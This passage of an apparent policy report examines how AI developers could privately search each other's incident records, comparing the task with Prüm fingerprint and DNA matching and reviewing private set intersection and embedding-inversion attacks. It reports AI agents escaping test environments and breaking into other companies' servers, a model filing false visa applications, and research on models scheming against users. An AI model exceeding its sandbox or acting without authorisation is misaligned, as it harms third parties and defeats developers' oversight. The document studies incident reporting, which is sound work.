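McGregor expects governments to have a harder time collecting incidents than security flaws because of the same worry about liability. Even the power of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to collect data on product hazards is still contested. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label them clearly as such. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the types of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary steps.

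By that logic, records of the Hugging Face break-in are easier to share than a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager. A search network could begin with security incidents, but it would then leave out many of the harms the AI Incident Database was created to record.

McGregor has run the database for eight years and has advised researchers and governments on six continents, so his explanation deserves weight. But it is only one person's account, and he gives no example of a report that a company decided not to write, though such an example would be hard to find. Other causes may matter as much. Until recently, hardly any laws required reports, and the main collections still use different definitions of an incident.

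The events of 2026 only partly fit his account. OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports on break-ins by their own models, despite the legal risk. But in some cases an outsider already knew. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, and a newspaper was asking Google questions. McGregor's explanation probably applies best to near misses, because they have no victim who can go public, so a developer runs much less risk by keeping quiet.

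### Safe harbours and duties to keep data

Zaheed Kara's proposals for GovAI address both the missing reports and the fear of writing them. Kara recommends that reporting laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and trial "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

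The safe harbour idea is older than the recent incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

Existing protections are weaker. According to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a developer about its regulator, but it doesn't stop an injured person from using the facts in the report. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users, as well as fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if they fail to report.

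American cybersecurity law offers a closer model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyber threats with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of sharing. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the Act may not cover a developer's account of how its own agent broke into another company.

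The Trump administration has moved towards leniency. In mid-October it was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) reported that a month later its task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. In December a memo gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). But agencies can only hold back their own penalties and can't cancel private lawsuits, which are what McGregor thinks companies fear.

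*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes making AI companies more liable for what their systems do. Companies currently face little legal risk for these break-ins. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acts alone. A broad safe harbour could reduce that risk further. A narrower one could prevent the report from being used as evidence but still let victims sue over the conduct if they can prove it with other evidence.

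Nobody seems to have tested whether developers would write fewer reports if others could search them, and the answer probably depends on the kind of record. Developers need raw logs to find bugs and monitor their agents, so they would probably keep recording them, but they might delete them sooner unless they had a duty to preserve them.

Written analyses are easier to avoid. McGregor himself advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. If A followed this advice, the lasting record of its escaped agent might be an instruction to check the network settings before each test. The instruction would make A's next test safer, but B would not find it by searching for escaped agents.

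Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive for risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company can report less by assessing less. They recommend setting minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest tools that would make reports easier to file.

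But developers also have reasons to record incidents. Victims may go public regardless of what a developer writes down, and a company that can't explain what its agent did will look careless to a regulator or a jury. McGregor tells corporate lawyers that incident reports are the best evidence for their claim that AI products are becoming safer.

A search network would probably discourage some written analyses, especially of near misses, unless the law protected them. It would be safer to build the network on data that developers must keep anyway, and to require developers to search it again when a serious query arrives. GovAI's proposal on preservation would be a start, but it would leave developers with huge logs and no standard description of what to look for.

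## The matching key: what could stand in for a fingerprint

Police in Vienna can search Spanish records for a fingerprint because a person's ridges barely change over a lifetime, both countries record them to a common standard, and hardly anyone else has the same ones. DNA profiles have the same advantages. The British Home Office's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* (2015) explains that EU rules require the laboratories that handle DNA and fingerprints to hold the same accreditation.

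Fingerprints and DNA profiles are matching keys, the standardised parts of records that computers compare. Developer A's report on its escaped agent has no obvious key. The developer could pick out an exact identifier, such as a server's address, fill in a standard form, or have a computer compare the report's wording with that of other reports. DNA is a useful benchmark for these options because scientists can calculate how often a DNA search goes wrong.

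### How computers compare DNA

A forensic DNA profile covers a small number of places on the genome, called loci. A person inherits one variant of each locus from each parent, and the laboratory records the pair as two numbers, such as 14 and 17. To compare two profiles, a computer checks whether both numbers agree at each locus that both laboratories measured.

A match on common variants is weak evidence that two DNA profiles come from the same person. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (Laurent, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. Suppose one variant makes up 20 percent of all copies of a locus in the population and another makes up 30 percent. About 12 percent of people then have that pair (2 × 0.2 × 0.3), leaving aside a small correction for shared ancestry. The formulas treat the loci as independent, so the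 probabilities multiply. The chance that a random person matches a profile with six such pairs is about 1 in 335,000. If both variants are rare, at 5 percent each, the chance of a match at only three loci is 1 in 8 million.

Prüm nevertheless counts loci, and a country reports a match only if at least six agree fully. Laurent and colleagues, some of whom work at INTERPOL, object that counting loci discards strong matches from damaged samples and lets through weaker ones on common variants. Until 2016, the United States similarly required ten loci for an automatic search, but it now accepts eight if the probability of a random match is low enough.

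Still, each extra locus makes a chance match much less likely. *Developing criteria and data to determine best options* puts the average probability that two unrelated people match at 1.2 in a billion on seven loci common to the American and European standard sets. On eight loci, the probability is ten times lower.

### Chance matches

A probability of one in a billion sounds negligible, but large databases make an enormous number of comparisons. The expected number of chance matches, in which the records do not in fact concern the same person or event, is:

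**records sent × records searched × probability that an unrelated pair matches**

If one country sends 1,000 records to a database of 100,000, the computer makes 100 million comparisons. With a false-match rate of one in a million, about 100 unrelated pairs will match. If the search also finds five genuine matches, an examiner has to pick them out of 105.

Prüm works on a much larger scale. In 2021 Germany sent about 585,000 DNA profiles abroad, and France had about 6 million in its database by the end of the year. Comparing all of those German profiles with the whole French database would be expected to produce about 4,200 chance matches on seven loci, or about 420 on eight. The real number must be far lower, because most modern profiles have more loci. Searching the French database for a single crime-scene profile on seven loci would produce only 0.007 expected chance matches. A key that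 is very reliable for one search can therefore produce thousands of chance matches in a mass comparison.

The Council of the European Union's *statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2021* (2022) warns that matches on six or seven loci may include false ones. The UK had worried about this before it joined. In a pilot, it sent nearly 2,500 profiles to four countries and got 118 matches. The Home Office then proposed to release a person's details only if the match met the stricter British standard, under which it estimated the chance of a wrong match at less than one in a billion. Other countries could search only the records of convicted people, and would need a formal legal request for the details of anyone who was a minor when the police took their DNA.

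Laurent and colleagues propose a more flexible rule. The people who run a database decide how many chance matches they can tolerate, say with 95 percent confidence. The computer then calculates how rare an agreement must be, given the loci both profiles share and the size of the database. This rule would also suit an AI network, because the number of records would keep growing and a developer could set the limit by how many false leads its engineers have time to check.

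### What the match statistics show

The newest country-level figures that are easy to obtain are for 2021. The Council restricted circulation of its *statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2024* (2025) and circulated the *statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2025* (2026) on 31 March 2026, but neither set seems to be public.

In the 2021 tables from the Council of the European Union, Germany counted 6,512 DNA matches with France, while France counted 6,713 with Germany. Nearly half of Germany's matches linked a known person in one database to a known person in the other, which does not solve a crime by itself. Another 2,403 linked a trace from an unsolved German case to a person in the French database. In 2013, national experts discussed whether to count only matches that could help an investigation, but they put off the decision.

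Fingerprint searches succeed less often when the key is partial. Germany sent 16,880 finger and palm prints from crime scenes to the Netherlands and confirmed 396 matches, about 2 percent. It also sent 1,477 full sets of fingerprints and confirmed 136 matches, about 9 percent. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of people involved. Most searches find nothing even with a good key, so any method for matching AI reports must recognise when there is no match.

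A correct match can also mislead. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at more than 40 crime scenes, including a murder scene. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* recounts how investigators eventually traced the DNA to swabs contaminated during manufacturing, rather than to a serial offender.

### Exact identifiers

The table gives a rough judgement of which of the four questions each kind of AI key could answer.

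| Key | Has anyone else seen this failure? | Has the same misuser appeared elsewhere? | Has another model shown this capability? | Has someone already reported this event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | Only if both used the same faulty software | Yes, until the person changes accounts | No | Yes, if both reports include it |
| Standard form | Narrows the search | Hardly | Only if both used the same test | Narrows the search |
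| Similar wording | Perhaps, as a list of candidates | Hardly | Weakly | Yes, as a list of candidates |

A's logs contain the address of the outside server that its agent entered. If the server's owner complained to an authority, the complaint probably contains the same address, and perhaps the address the agent connected from. A search on either address would link the two reports, and the authority would learn that the intruder was an AI agent. The same search might have linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's test sooner, if OpenAI had extracted the addresses from its logs.

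But it would not find developer B's incident, because B's agent had a different name, connected from a different address and entered a different server. If both agents had escaped through the same flaw in the same test software, the flaw's number in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities could link them. But a flaw gets a CVE number only after someone finds and reports it, and A's mistake in setting up its own server would not normally get one.

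Email addresses, payment details and network addresses are more useful for finding a person who misuses AI. They fail when the person opens a new account with new details, and network addresses produce false matches when many people share one, as at a university. Developers could also compare file hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Two developers who find the same malicious program will get the same hash, but the hashes will no longer match if the attacker changes a single character in the file.

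A model's version number would be an unreliable key for matching reports of failures. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither of the two main public incident databases has a field for it. A developer can also change a model's instructions or safeguards without changing the version number, and outsiders may not know the name of an unreleased model.

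### Standard forms

A form with fixed fields could describe an incident even when it has no useful identifier. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, developed one for the OECD. They collected 88 criteria from four existing frameworks and kept 29, mostly those that appeared in at least three of the four. Only seven are mandatory. The European Commission also has templates for serious-incident reports. These forms should make reports easier to compare, but they were not designed to identify an incident the way DNA identifies a person.

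Existing records have much less in common. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found only six compatible fields: the incident's number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Each database assigns its own numbers, so these are useless for matching, and titles and descriptions are free text. The remaining three fields would help to find a second report of A's escape, but a search for the same developer would exclude B.

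A field for the type of incident avoids that problem but produces many chance matches. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted tens of thousands of incidents from the news into 25 narrow categories. Two of these, weak performance and a category that includes cyberattacks and weapons, each accounted for nearly a fifth of the incidents. With shares like these, roughly one in ten unrelated pairs would fall into the same category. If a developer compared 1,000 reports with 100,000 on this field alone, it could expect about 10 million chance matches. Requiring the same month as well would still leave more than 800,000, if the reports were spread evenly over a year.

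Adding fields to a report form helps matching less than adding loci to a DNA profile, because the answers on a form tend to go together. For example, an agent that escapes from a hacking test will usually also be labelled "autonomous", "unintended" and "cybersecurity". One unusual detail, such as a rare error message, may be stronger evidence of a match than all three labels, just as three rare pairs of DNA variants can be stronger evidence than six common ones.

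### People fill in forms differently

People may assign the same incident report to different categories, whereas laboratories should get the same DNA profile whenever they test the same person's blood. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database uses several classification systems, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Some systems sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and none covers the whole database.

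Several researchers have measured how often people agree, usually with Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, people judged whether incidents belonged to a given topic. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for AI chatbots. An AI model agreed with the people somewhat better than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81, but there were only three or four human raters per topic. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) found a similar pattern when two people and a language model classified how organisations had responded to incidents. Agreement was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between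 the model and each of them. For one category, protections against conflicts of interest, agreement between the two people was only 0.17.

AI has not always done better than people. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people's agreement with one another on five security incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, while ChatGPT's agreement with them was only about 0.55. The paper used a different agreement index, and models have improved a lot since then.

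Everyone in a network could use the same AI model to fill in the forms, which would remove most disagreements between raters. But the model's answers would still depend on what each developer had written. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk, or mark them as fitting none. The models could not agree on some incidents. The categories also worked less well for incidents written up like news stories than for security reports. A's engineers and the owner of the server would presumably describe the break-in just as differently.

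The best result comes from *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), in which engineers classified the causes of failures in services that run AI models. They tested a draft rulebook, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When they later checked 31 incidents, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89. This suggests that developers could agree quite well if they trained on the same rules. But the engineers chose from only four broad causes, so at least a quarter of pairs of unrelated incidents would match by chance. Finer categories would reduce chance matches but probably also agreement.

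Small disagreements add up when a search compares several fields. If two people filling in the form for the same incident agree on each field 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven mandatory OECD fields only 48 percent of the time. A search that required all seven to match would miss more than half of the genuine matches. The search would have to allow some differences, which would produce more chance matches.

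### Where one incident ends

A fingerprint comes from one finger, but there is no rule for where one AI incident ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count repeated failures and harm from many copies of the same model. A could file its agent's escape and the break-in as one incident, while a regulator might want a separate report on each.

Real cases are even harder to separate into incidents. Most people would probably call the attack on Hugging Face one incident, although hundreds of agents took part. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted in May and August could be counted as one fault, two episodes or 20 false applications, and a developer that searched for "a single unauthorised application in August" might miss the case.

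A single incident can also have several reports. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). A network that matched individual reports would therefore find many links between accounts of the same event. An authority compiling statistics on double reporting would want these links, but a developer looking for similar failures elsewhere would have to filter them out.

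### Comparing the wording

Computers can also compare reports without a form. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software then measures how close two lists are. "The agent left its sandbox" and "the model reached the internet from a closed test" should have similar embeddings although they share hardly any words. All participants would have to use the same embedding model, much as laboratories have to measure the same loci.

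Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested this on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database. For each new report, software ranked the known incidents by similarity. The best method put the right incident in the top three 98 percent of the time. With titles alone the figure was 77 percent, and with an older keyword method it was 58 percent.

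One of their examples shows why comparing wording can work better than comparing the fields of a form. After a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline reported that 54 workers had received treatment and another that 24 had gone to hospital. An exact search on the number of people harmed would treat these headlines as two events, but a reader can easily see that they describe the same one.

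However, the test was easier than a search between developers would be. Each report belonged to an incident in the database, so the computer never had to decide whether a match existed. News reports of the same event also tend to repeat the same names, places and quotations, which A's and B's confidential reports would not share.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder task. For each report, their system listed up to 300 similar ones, half chosen by the full text and half by fields such as the cause and the people involved. A second model then judged whether each pair described the same event. It found 82 percent of the true pairs, but only 51 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct. Its overall accuracy was as high as 96 percent only because most of the pairs were unrelated.

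These figures imply that the system wrongly linked about 3 percent of the unrelated pairs, which the researchers had chosen to look similar. At that rate, a list of 300 candidates would produce about nine false leads per search. That could be manageable, since an examiner in Vienna may have to check ten sets of fingerprints from Spain alone. But because of these errors, text similarity should produce a ranked list for a person to check, and nobody should treat a high score as a confirmed match.

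The errors are much worse if a computer joins matches into chains. If report 1 resembles report 2, and report 2 resembles report 3, the computer may group all three even though 1 and 3 are unrelated. When Zhang and colleagues allowed this, they got a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly their whole collection. They then required every report in a group to match every other one, which worked much better, although on a test set the system still produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents.

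Combining wording with exact fields can also reduce errors. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected social media posts about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users. To avoid counting an incident twice, the researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups if their texts were similar enough and they named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They also checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the method can still miss duplicates or merge separate incidents.

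That rule would suit the question about double reporting, but it would never connect A with B, because their products are different. All three of these matching systems look for reports of the same event. None of them tests whether another agent has failed for the same reason, which is what A wants to know.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to causes. Suppose developer C's agent got out because an employee gave it a password. C's report might still read almost exactly like A's, since both might say that an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server. B's agent may have escaped through a badly configured server, as A's did, but B might describe this as "a tool-access failure during evaluation". An embedding could easily rank C's report above B's as a match for A's. Russo and colleagues note that their method may overlook causes that a report doesn't state, and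 suggest using language models to find deeper links. Today's best models could read A's and B's full reports and would probably compare their causes much better than a similarity score does.

But they would need access to both texts, and so would anyone checking the result. An examiner can compare two fingerprints without learning whose they are, but a person comparing two failures needs the reports, or enough of them to recognise what went wrong. Embeddings are not a safe substitute, because an attacker can sometimes recover much of the original text from them.

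### Capability findings

Capability findings need a different key because there may be no event to match. Suppose developer A turns off its new model's safeguards and has it attack a copy of a company network ten times, and the model succeeds three times. Developer B's model solves 80 percent of a set of hacking puzzles. Both developers might report "advanced hacking skills", but their results don't show whether the models can do the same things. A might also get a much better result by giving its model more time or better tools.

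The name and version of a test would make a better key than a description of the skill it measures. Developers would also have to record which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, whether its safeguards were on, and the result. Agarwal and Nene's proposed common schema has 30 fields, but none for a test result.

A search could then compare two models only on tests that had been run on both, much as a DNA search compares only shared loci. If A and B had no tests in common, the search should return "not comparable", because "no match" would suggest that B's model lacked the skill. Outside evaluators could help by running the same test on every firm's models.

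The key would not have to be unique. A fingerprint that matched three people would be nearly useless to the police, but a government needs to know if models from three developers pass the same test for a dangerous capability. A match would be misleading if a model passed for the wrong reason. For example, if the answers have leaked into the training data of several models, all of them may pass without having the capability, much as contaminated swabs produced the same DNA at dozens of crime scenes.

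If OpenAI's agents had scored well using answers stolen from Hugging Face, the score would have been poor evidence that they could solve the test's problems. The break-in was much better evidence of their hacking skills, but a search that compared only test scores would have missed it.

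## Confidentiality: hiding questions and records from competitors

Prüm mainly protects the identity of individuals. When Austria searches Spanish fingerprint records, it sees matching prints but no names until an official in Spain releases them. The European Parliament and Council require countries to leave any other directly identifying data out of the DNA profiles, fingerprints and facial images they open to searches, and to encrypt the data they send. EPRIS pseudonymises names by replacing them with coded strings that nobody in another country or at Europol should be able to reverse.

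Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but the country receiving a query can still read it. If Austria sends Spain a fingerprint, Spain's system has to decrypt it to compare it. Prüm doesn't hide who is asking either. The router's operator logs which country sent each query, when, and which databases replied. This rarely matters to police forces, since they aren't competitors.

The regulation also limits Prüm to non-classified information. A report on what an unreleased model can do would be a trade secret, and a government might also classify it.

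### What developers would want to hide

Suppose developer A wants to ask developer B whether one of B's agents has also escaped from a test. Between them, the two firms might want to hide:

- the question, because B could guess from it that A's agent has escaped
- the existence of a record, because a yes would reveal an incident that B has not announced
- the number of records, because a firm with 40 would look more careless than a firm with four, even if it only kept better logs
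- unreleased models, whose names and abilities may appear in the reports
- security weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet
- users' data, such as account details and network addresses

Prüm's measures would help with the last of these, but they would do little for the others.

### Why hashing is not enough

One way to compare reports without showing them is to hash them. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can calculate the text from the code. B could hash each of its standard forms and give A the codes, and A could check whether any of them matched the codes for its own forms.

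But if there are few possible forms, A can decode B's list without reversing the hashes. Suppose a form records one of 20 failure types, 50 models, 12 classes of harm and 365 dates. That gives 20 × 50 × 12 × 365 = 4.38 million combinations. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds, and A can then look up each of B's codes in the results to get a readable copy of B's entire log.

Names have the same weakness, because anyone can hash a list of common first names and surnames. The Prüm II Regulation requires countries to disguise names and aliases in EPRIS, but not dates of birth, nationality or gender, which would help an attacker narrow the list. The regulation doesn't specify how to disguise the names, so it is hard to judge how well they will resist this kind of guessing.

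The designers of SecureDNA, a free screening service for companies that make DNA to order, faced a similar problem. The companies need to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Customers' orders may be trade secrets, and the list could help someone who wanted to make a pathogen or avoid detection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains why a secret key can't protect both by itself. If both sides add the same key before hashing, outsiders can no longer decode the hashes. But each side needs the key to make its own hashes, so each can still decode the other's.

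SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, which runs a key server. The company disguises each piece of an order with a random number and sends it to the server, which applies the key but cannot read the piece. The company then removes the random number to get a code, which it can check against the hashed list. Since nobody can make a code without the server, the server can block anyone who requests a suspicious number of them. To avoid relying on one server, the designers split the key among several, for example five, so that any three together can make a code.

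The system has been in use since late 2022. Baum and colleagues tested it on 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from real orders and found no random false alarms. A typical check took less time than most web pages take to load, and the prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year. This is probably the closest working precedent for a private search of dangerous-capability reports, because the list being searched is itself hazardous. Its task is easier, though, because DNA sequences can be matched exactly.

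### How two developers can compare records privately

Two developers can also compare records without a key server by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which items they both hold and little else. One version relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order, an idea Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

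1. A and B use the same hash function to turn each of their records into a number.
2. Each firm chooses a secret exponent. It raises its numbers to that power, keeps only the remainders after dividing by an agreed prime number, and sends these to the other firm.
3. Each firm raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and again keeps the remainders. B sends A's numbers back in their original order.
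4. A compares the two lists. If a number appears in both, both firms hold that record.

In a toy example with the prime 23, A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5. A asks about one record, which hashes to 4. B has that record and another, which hashes to 9.

| Stage | A's record | B's first record | B's second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| After the owner's exponent | 4³ = 64, remainder 18 | 4⁵ = 1,024, remainder 12 | 9⁵ = 59,049, remainder 8 |
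| After the other firm's exponent | 18⁵, remainder 3 | 12³, remainder 3 | 8³, remainder 6 |

A finds a 3 in both lists, so it knows that B has the same record. The 6 matches nothing, and A can't work out which record it came from because it doesn't know B's exponent. With a prime as small as 23, A could try every exponent, but real systems use numbers too large for this to work.

B sees only the 18, so it doesn't learn what A asked or, unless A tells it, whether there was a match. B might object, since after a match A would know about B's escaped agent while B knew nothing about A's. The firms could agree that both receive the result, as both countries do in a Prüm DNA search.

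The method also prevents A from decoding B's list by hashing all 4.38 million combinations on its own computers, because A can't apply B's exponent to its guesses. But A could submit all 4.38 million as questions. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best two-party methods compare sets of millions of items in less than a second, so A could copy B's log almost at once. B can see how many items A has submitted, though, and could refuse to answer if there were too many.

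In the basic version, A can also count B's records. B could hide the number by adding dummy records, which would look the same as real ones and match nothing.

Some versions reveal only how many items the two sides share. Advertisers use them to count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. *PrivacyGo* (2025) found that even this count can help an attacker infer whether a particular person is in the overlap, and adds a random number of dummy entries to mask the true count.

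### Comparing records among several developers

A could run a separate search with each rival, but it would then learn which of them had a match. A joint search could hide this, though the technology is less mature and most methods find only items that every participant holds. These methods would be little use to A, which would want to hear about even one other escaped agent.

Ling and colleagues improved on these methods. With large sets, their protocol was up to 23 times faster than an earlier one that also guards against participants who cheat, but in some other settings it was about ten times slower. AI developers would probably have fairly small sets of finished reports, so they might gain little from the improvement. The protocol also assumes that two particular participants don't collude.

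A threshold search is more flexible because it finds items that at least a chosen number of participants hold. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* does this with points on a curve. With a threshold of three, all participants who hold the same record use a shared secret key to derive the same parabola, and every parabola is chosen to have the value zero at an agreed place. Each participant then sends a different point on the parabola to a central computer, which needs three points to determine the curve. If the parabola through three participants' points is zero at the agreed place, this shows that they hold the same record, without revealing what the record contains.

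The researchers tested this on network logs from 33 institutions, with up to 144,045 internet addresses each. The search took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have needed several days. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a test closer to the size of an AI network. With five participants, a threshold of three and 65,536 items each, the search took about 207 seconds. Speed should therefore not be a serious obstacle if reports have exact keys.

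The simpler version of the curve method requires trusting every participant, because any one of them could give the secret key to whoever runs the central computer. That person could then test every possible record against the points, just as A could with plain hashes. A second version prevents this by dividing the keys among several holders, but it requires more communication. In both versions, the central computer's operator can see which participants share a record, for example that A, C and D all had the same unnamed problem.

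The Canadian network that provided the test data has not adopted the method. Its 106 institutions send their logs in readable form to CANARIE, the organisation that runs the network, although some hesitate to share complete logs.

When governments link citizens' records from several sources, they mostly rely on a trusted organisation, such as the US Census Bureau. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative designed with one such organisation. Participants send disguised data to a neutral collector, which can read only the records that match. The participants learn nothing about each other's data, not even how many records matched.

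An AI safety institute could act as the collector. It would learn that firms A and B had the same problem and could decide what to tell them. Neither firm would have to show the institute its other records. But the design depends on the collector not colluding with any participant, and some developers might not trust an institute that belonged to a rival's government.

### Reports that are similar but not identical

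All these methods need keys that match exactly. If A's form gives the date as 3 May and B's gives it as 4 May, the hashes will be completely different and the search will find nothing. Small differences like this are common when two people describe the same incident.

"Fuzzy" private set intersection finds near-matches. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats each record as a point in space and looks for points within a chosen distance of each other. Its protocol first gives nearby points the same label, to avoid comparing every possible pair. It then calculates the exact distance between points that share a label and discards those too far apart. Neither side sees the other's points during this process. The protocol ran 9 to 145 times faster than two earlier ones.

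This could work for a form with a few numerical fields, but free text would be much harder. Yang and colleagues tested points with 4 to 16 dimensions, while text embeddings commonly have 768 to 1,536. The computation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so 768 dimensions would take about 48 times as much as 16.

The protocol's main problem may be its assumption that each record in a firm's own set clearly differs from all the others in at least one dimension. This may often be untrue of AI logs, because the same agent can make the same mistake many times. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would probably have produced 20 nearly identical records. A firm could merge such records first, but it would need a reliable way to decide which ones belonged together.

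Older methods for linking records don't need this assumption. Many compress each record into a rough code that similar records are likely to share. The developers could compare these codes by ordinary private set intersection, which is fast. But they would miss some genuine matches and find some false ones.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Exchanging embeddings instead could still expose the text, even though a list of 1,536 numbers looks unreadable. An attacker can train one AI model to guess the text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. The second model compares the guess's embedding with the original, rewords the guess to bring the two closer together, and repeats this several times.

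Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried this on OpenAI and Mistral embeddings of texts 60 to 80 characters long. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones word for word from OpenAI's embeddings. The figures for Mistral were 31.6 and 18.5 percent. Many of the other guesses were close in meaning to the original text. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five GPUs, which any AI developer could afford.

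These figures may understate the risk, because Elaasar and Lopes tested only one version of the attack, with few rounds of correction. The researchers who introduced the method in 2023 recovered 92 percent of their texts exactly in their best test, though they used different texts and an older embedding model.

A common defence is to add a little random noise to each embedding. This hardly affects searches, and it used to defeat most attacks. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a model to remove much of the noise before guessing the text. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how closely the recovered word sequences matched the original. An earlier attack scored 0.63 without noise and 0.19 with it. The new attack scored 0.49 despite the noise. It scored 0.72 on a set of toxic prompts it had not seen in training, which is worrying because incident reports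 may quote the prompts that caused the incident.

Longer texts are harder to recover. The new attack scored only 0.08 on news items about twice as long as the other texts, so an attacker probably couldn't recover A's whole report from a single embedding. But search systems often split long documents into short passages and embed each one, which would make recovery easier again.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the main attacks and finds that they all require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. In a search network, every rival would have access to the model, because all participants would have to use the same one to get comparable results. Developers should therefore protect embeddings of reports as carefully as the reports themselves.

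### The small number of developers

Cryptography can hide everything except the answer, and with only a handful of leading developers, the answer may be enough to identify the firm with the matching record. Suppose five developers run a joint search and A learns that exactly one of the others has a match. Without other information, the chance that it is B is one in four. If only B and C are known to be testing the kind of agent involved, the chance rises to one in two. If C then tells A that it has never had such a problem, A knows that the record is B's.

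A could also repeat the search after a firm joined or left the network. If the answer changed from no to yes on the day B joined, the match would almost certainly be B's.

A no can reveal as much as a yes. If A asks whether anyone else has a model that can break into a well-defended network and gets a no, it learns that it is ahead of all four rivals, according to their records. A might then decide it can safely delay its release or charge more.

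One remedy is to answer only when the number of matching firms reaches a minimum, as a threshold search does. With a threshold of three that includes A's own record, a yes means that at least two of the other four firms have a match. If exactly two do, B is in three of the six possible pairs. A therefore still has at least an even chance of being right if it guesses B. A threshold of two would add no protection, because A already counts as one.

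The threshold would also withhold the answers that A most needs. If B were the only other firm whose agent had escaped in the same way, A would hear nothing until a third firm's agent did too. Thresholds suit the Canadian institutions better, because there are more than a hundred of them and attackers often target many at once.

Adding noise to the count doesn't help much either. An advertiser with 10,000 matches can still use a count that is off by 20. But A mainly needs to know whether there are no matches or one, and any noise large enough to hide that difference would also hide the answer from A.

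A larger network would hide participants better when the incident is ordinary. Hospitals, banks, platforms like Hugging Face and independent evaluators could all have seen an agent misbehave, so learning that one of 200 participants has a match would reveal little about B. But this wouldn't work for the most dangerous capabilities, because everyone would know that only a few firms had models advanced enough to have them.

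### Secure hardware and rate limits

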